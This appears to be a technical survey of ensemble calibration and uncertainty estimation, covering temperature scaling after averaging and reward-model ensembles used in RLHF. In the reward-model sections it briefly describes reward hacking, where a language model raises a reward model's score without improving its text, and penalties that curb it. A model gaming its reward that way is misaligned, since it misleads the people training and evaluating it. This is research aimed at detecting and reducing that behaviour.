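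The two classifiers agree on 68% of reviews. Their average confidence on these is 0.8, but they are right 94% of the time. On the 32% where they disagree, the average confidence is 0.5, which is correct. Overall, the ensemble is underconfident because it is right 80% of the time, no more often than its members, but has an average confidence of 0.70. If the second classifier were a copy of the first, a confidence of 0.8 would be correct whenever they agree. Real members fall somewhere between copies and independent sources, and finding out where requires labelled data.

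For two labels, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive a stronger result. Let p be the predicted probability of "positive" and y be 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones. The mean of

(y − p)² − p(1 − p)

is zero for a calibrated classifier and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging two classifiers puts this quantity below the mean of their separate values by half the mean squared difference between their probabilities, or 0.058 in the example. So two calibrated classifiers with two labels never average to a calibrated one unless they give the same probabilities.

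### Calibrating after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Prediction | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8 | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Average of the uncorrected networks | 78.4 | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with temperature scaling | 70.8 | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4 | 0.132 | 0.859 |
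| Average of the uncorrected networks, then temperature scaling | 78.4 | 0.034 | 0.770 |

The uncorrected networks were overconfident, so averaging improved their calibration by lowering their confidence. Many earlier studies tested only overconfident networks, which helps explain the belief that ensembles are inherently calibrated. When the members were already calibrated, averaging raised the ECE from 0.021 to 0.132. The inequality accounts for more than half of that error, because calibrated members with 70.8% accuracy cannot give the ensemble an average confidence much above 0.71, and the ensemble's accuracy is 78.4%. Disagreement among members about the label accounts for the rest.

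Averaging dropout passes can also worsen calibration within a single network. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on blended pairs of photographs, a technique that tends to make them underconfident, and then used MC dropout. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.049 for single predictions to 0.091. An ensemble of dropout networks averages over the passes and then over the members, and both steps lower confidence.

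The remedy is to average first and fit one temperature afterwards:

q(y) ∝ p̄(y)^(1/T)

In the example with two classifiers, T = 0.5 turns 0.8 into 0.94 and leaves 0.5 unchanged, and both values are correct. Rahaman and Thiery found that the best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 as a safeguard for small held-out sets, but this would prevent the correction.

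*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that temperature scaling can change an ensemble's label when it is applied to each member before averaging. Scaling after averaging never changes the label. For example, if three members have logit differences of 4, −1 and −1 in favour of "positive", their average probability is 0.51 and the ensemble's label is "positive". Scaling each member with T = 0.5 changes the differences to 8, −2 and −2, which lowers the average to 0.41 and changes the ensemble's label to "negative", although each member's label stays the same.

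The effect of applying temperatures before or after averaging varies between models. Wu and Gales compared the two orders for four types of image classifier. For LeNet, a small and old design, the ECE was 0.116 without correction, 0.032 with temperatures applied before averaging and 0.022 with one applied after. For DenseNet-121, it was 0.016 in all three cases, evidently because the members' overconfidence and the effect of averaging had already cancelled each other out.

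All these measurements come from photographs. The inequality holds for any softmax classifier, including text models, but the size of the effect depends on how much the members differ. A temperature below 1 can also make an ensemble overconfident on unfamiliar text. If an ensemble gives a review in an unfamiliar dialect a cautious 0.70, T = 0.5 raises it to 0.84, and testing on held-out reviews in the ordinary dialect would not reveal the problem. Rahaman and Thiery did find that calibration after averaging still worked on photographs with added noise, where the ECE was 0.017 with the correction and 0.151 without it. However, those networks were trained on only 1,000 images, and the uncorrected ensemble was less calibrated than its single members.

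### Members with different scales and vocabularies

Combining models of different designs adds another difficulty, because an overconfident model has too much influence on the average. Suppose two language models answer a multiple-choice question with probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and a third gives B a probability of 0.99. The average for B is 0.60, so the ensemble chooses B even though two of the three models favor A. If the third model is right only 58% of the time at that confidence, correcting its probability to 0.58 lowers the average for B to 0.46, and the ensemble chooses A.

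Calibrating twice can therefore make sense, once to put the members on a common scale and once after averaging. Wu and Gales did this with a weighted mixture of their four architectures. They calibrated each architecture's ensemble of ten networks, then chose the weights that maximized the likelihood of the held-out labels. LeNet received a weight of 0.02 and the most accurate architecture 0.49. A second calibration of the mixture reduced its ECE from 0.022 to 0.012. The mixture's accuracy was 83.75%, compared with 83.45% for the best architecture's ensemble alone.

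Multiple-choice letters exist in every vocabulary, but different models can split free text into different tokens. One model might treat "Edinburgh" as a single token while another splits it into "Edin" and "burgh". Suppose that after the words "It is", the first model gives "Edinburgh" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "Edin" a probability of 0.9. An average over tokens would count these as two different answers with a probability of 0.45 each.

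Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens gives a probability for the whole word, which can be averaged across models. Scores normalised by token count still aren't comparable between models that split words differently. A word with probability 0.9 has a log-probability per token of −0.105 if it is one token and −0.053 if it is two, so a shared perplexity threshold would favour the model with shorter tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead avoids this.

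Ensemble members can word the same answer differently, which causes problems even when their vocabularies match. If one member starts the answer with "The" and another starts it with "It", B counts this as disagreement, as token-level BALD does. Averaging next-token predictions also requires all members to continue the same text, so some have to continue a sentence that they would rarely have started.

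Grouping whole answers by meaning solves both problems and needs no access to token probabilities. It also shows disagreement between members, which semantic entropy computed from a single model cannot detect. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 45 pairs for ten answers from one model to 1,225 pairs for ten answers from each of five models.

### Members fine-tuned from one checkpoint

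Disagreement between ensemble members is informative only if they can make different mistakes. Training a large language model several times from scratch is rarely affordable, so most ensembles of text models start from copies of one pre-trained network. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested how informative disagreement between such copies is.

A reward model is a network that scores a text according to how much people would like it. Developers use these scores to train language models. The reward model itself learns from comparisons in which a person chose the better of two texts. If the two texts have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the one with score r₁ is

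1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

To make each member of their ensemble, Gleave and Irving copied a language model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a score, and fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started with a different random last layer and was trained on a random half of the comparisons, with double weight. The main model had 417 million parameters, and some experiments used versions with 117 million and 1.3 billion.

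The researchers first used disagreement for active learning. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label of the one that seemed most informative, until they had 4,096 labels. They tried three rules:

- Choose the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5.
- Choose the comparison on which the members' probabilities have the highest variance.
- Pick one member at random and choose the comparison to which it gives the highest reward.

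None of these rules did significantly better than random choice over five training runs. The failure of the rule based on probabilities near 0.5 is easy to explain, because people often disagree about summaries. Even the 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on all of the roughly 93,000 comparisons, matched the human choice only 65% of the time. A probability near 0.5 may mean the comparison is a toss-up, and labelling a toss-up teaches the model little. Selecting by variance between ensemble members should avoid toss-ups, so the failure of that rule was more surprising.

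Poor variance estimates were one possible cause. Another was that all comparisons were about equally informative, in which case no rule could have beaten random choice. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it in place of the human labellers. They drew new labels from its probabilities and trained an ensemble on part of the data. Because they now knew the true probability of every label, they could measure each prediction's error as its KL divergence from the true probabilities, without noise from the labels.

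The rank correlation between the members' variance and this error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore accounted for at most about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in the ranking of errors. The correlation was slightly higher for larger networks, and giving the members different random halves of the data made no significant difference. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated, so a user who checked only calibration would not have noticed that variance was weakly related to error.

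Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one pre-trained model. This is plausible. If that model represents whether a summary is fluent but not whether its figures are correct, every fine-tuned copy may overrate the same fluent but incorrect summary. However, the experiment does not isolate this cause, because it includes no separately pre-trained members for comparison.

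A correlation of 0.36 is also hard to judge because even a perfect estimate of spread would not reach 1, since a prediction with a wide spread can be accurate by luck. Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough, which seems optimistic. For normally distributed predictions, a variance estimated from K members has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100% with three members and only 22% with 42. More members would remove the remaining noise but not the errors that all of them share.

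They tested only one task, which they name as a main limitation. Choosing among existing pairs of summaries may also understate the value of active learning, since newly written pairs could be more informative.

### Attempts to make reward models differ

The most direct remedy is to vary the pre-training. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Eisenstein and others proposed pre-training with different random seeds in 2023. Their paper is titled "Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking", where reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without improving the text.

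To use fewer resources, Zhai and colleagues gave each member its own LoRA adapter on a shared language model. They added a term to the training objective that pushes the adapters apart. To compute it, they stack the members' A matrices and divide the sum of the stack's singular values by its Frobenius norm, a measure of its overall size. For two adapters with one row of length 1 each, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

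On Llama 2 7B, a single fully fine-tuned model predicted human preferences with 68.5% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for an ensemble of five ordinary adapters and 72.0% for an ensemble of five diversified ones. On a smaller model, all three were between 69.4% and 69.7%. The ECE values, which lie between 0.48 and 0.52, are hard to interpret because the definition appears to bin pairs by the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Nearly every bin would then contain only right or only wrong predictions, so even a calibrated model would have a high ECE.

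Zhai and colleagues then trained language models to maximize the reward minus a multiple of the standard deviation across ensemble members. On summaries, this penalty stopped the decline in quality that otherwise followed long training, as judged by a larger reward model. Disagreement between the diversified adapters also rose more gradually as the language model moved away from its starting point. This suggests that disagreement follows unfamiliarity on average over a training run, but it doesn't show that, of two answers, the one with more disagreement is more likely to have a wrong score.

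### Why large variance is not evidence of a good estimate

Later work reported wide disagreement between reward models, which might seem to answer the worry about diversity. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, compared ten reward models with identical training settings on four sets of questions with a preferred and a rejected answer. Scores ran from 1 to 20. The table gives the median variance across the ten models:

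| Questions | Score of the preferred answer | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat, hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 means that scores for the same answer typically differ from their mean by about 2 points. Much of this variation doesn't affect which answer a model prefers. Training uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 3 to every score of one model changes neither its loss nor its choices. Ten models could rank every pair of answers identically and their scores could still have a large variance. On the reasoning questions, almost all of the variance disappears when we look at differences between scores instead of the scores themselves.

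Differences in scale between models can also make the variance misleading. Suppose two models always prefer the same answer, but one model's scores are twice as far apart. When one answer is clearly better, the score differences might be 4 and 8, with a variance of 8. When the answers are nearly tied, the differences might be 0.1 and 0.2, with a variance of 0.005. The variance is highest where both models are most likely to be right. Gleave and Irving avoided most of this problem by measuring the variance of probabilities instead of scores.

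The ten "independently trained" models also shared every layer except the last. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned one Gemma model with two billion parameters, froze it, and trained ten final linear layers on top. Training the shared model took 51 hours and the ten layers together took 7, while ten complete models would have needed about 510 hours and ten times the storage. But each score is a weighted sum of the elements of the vector that the frozen model produces for an answer, so two answers with the same vector get the same ten scores even if they differ in quality. Disagreement among the final layers therefore cannot reveal what the shared model fails to represent.

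Showing that disagreement correlates with error requires comparing the two for each text, as Gleave and Irving did, because a table of variances doesn't show which preferences were wrong.

Banerjee and colleagues offer indirect evidence from training language models. Their reward models were twenty final layers on a single Llama model with one billion parameters, which they trained along with the layers. They centred the rewards for each prompt and divided them by their variance, so that scores on which the reward models disagreed had less influence. With Qwen2.5-7B, the chance of ending up worse than the starting model, as judged by another reward model, fell from 28–64% to 5–7%, depending on how far training could move the model. With the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the gain was modest or absent when that limit was tight and reached 13 percentage points when it was loosest. Subtracting a multiple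 of the variance instead hardly helped either model.

The Qwen result suggests that the variances contain useful information, but dividing by them also rescales the reward differently for each text. Repeating the training with the same variances shuffled among the texts would separate the two effects. The theory behind the method assumes correct variances, so it does not resolve this question. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) illustrates the theory with a simulated choice among three answers, where using the variances cuts the chance of a worse outcome from 39% to 0.15%. The simulation draws the errors from those same variances, so disagreement is guaranteed to track error.

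### Where ensembles clearly help

A shared checkpoint does not always make an ensemble useless. Vazhentsev and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of ELECTRA, each on a random 90% of the training data, and compared them with softmax confidence from a single copy. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better:

| Score | Names, per token | Names, per sentence | SST-2 | MRPC | CoLA |
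|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 6.08 | 18.81 | 17.93 | 22.32 | 49.48 |
| Ensemble, averaged maximum probability | 4.16 | 13.93 | 12.13 | 13.01 | 43.73 |
| Ensemble, probability variance | 4.02 | 13.18 | 12.02 | 20.70 | 50.15 |

When marking names, only the ensemble improved substantially on softmax confidence for single tokens, where MC dropout with 20 passes reached just 6.04. Part of the ensemble's improvement may come from fewer errors instead of better ranking, since the area depends on both. The distance score with spectral normalisation takes much less computation than the ensemble, but was about as good on SST-2 and better on CoLA.

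The choice of score matters here too. The variance between members was excellent for names but barely better than softmax confidence on MRPC and slightly worse on CoLA. The averaged probability helped on every task. An ensemble can therefore be worth the extra computation for its averaged probability, even when disagreement between its members is a poor guide to errors. This fits Gleave and Irving's finding that the probabilities were calibrated but the variance was uninformative.

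There is also some support for combining ensembles with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani's ten LSTMs with MC dropout predicted the Penn Treebank better together than one did alone, though that result concerns prediction quality, not error detection. Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues provide the code for a comparison of Bayesian methods on six text-classification datasets in *uncertainty-bench*, and encourage further work on hybrid methods.

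SGLD produces many networks in a single training run instead of training each one separately. On the Penn Treebank, however, Gan and colleagues gained less from averaging such networks than Zaremba and colleagues had gained from averaging only two separately trained ones.
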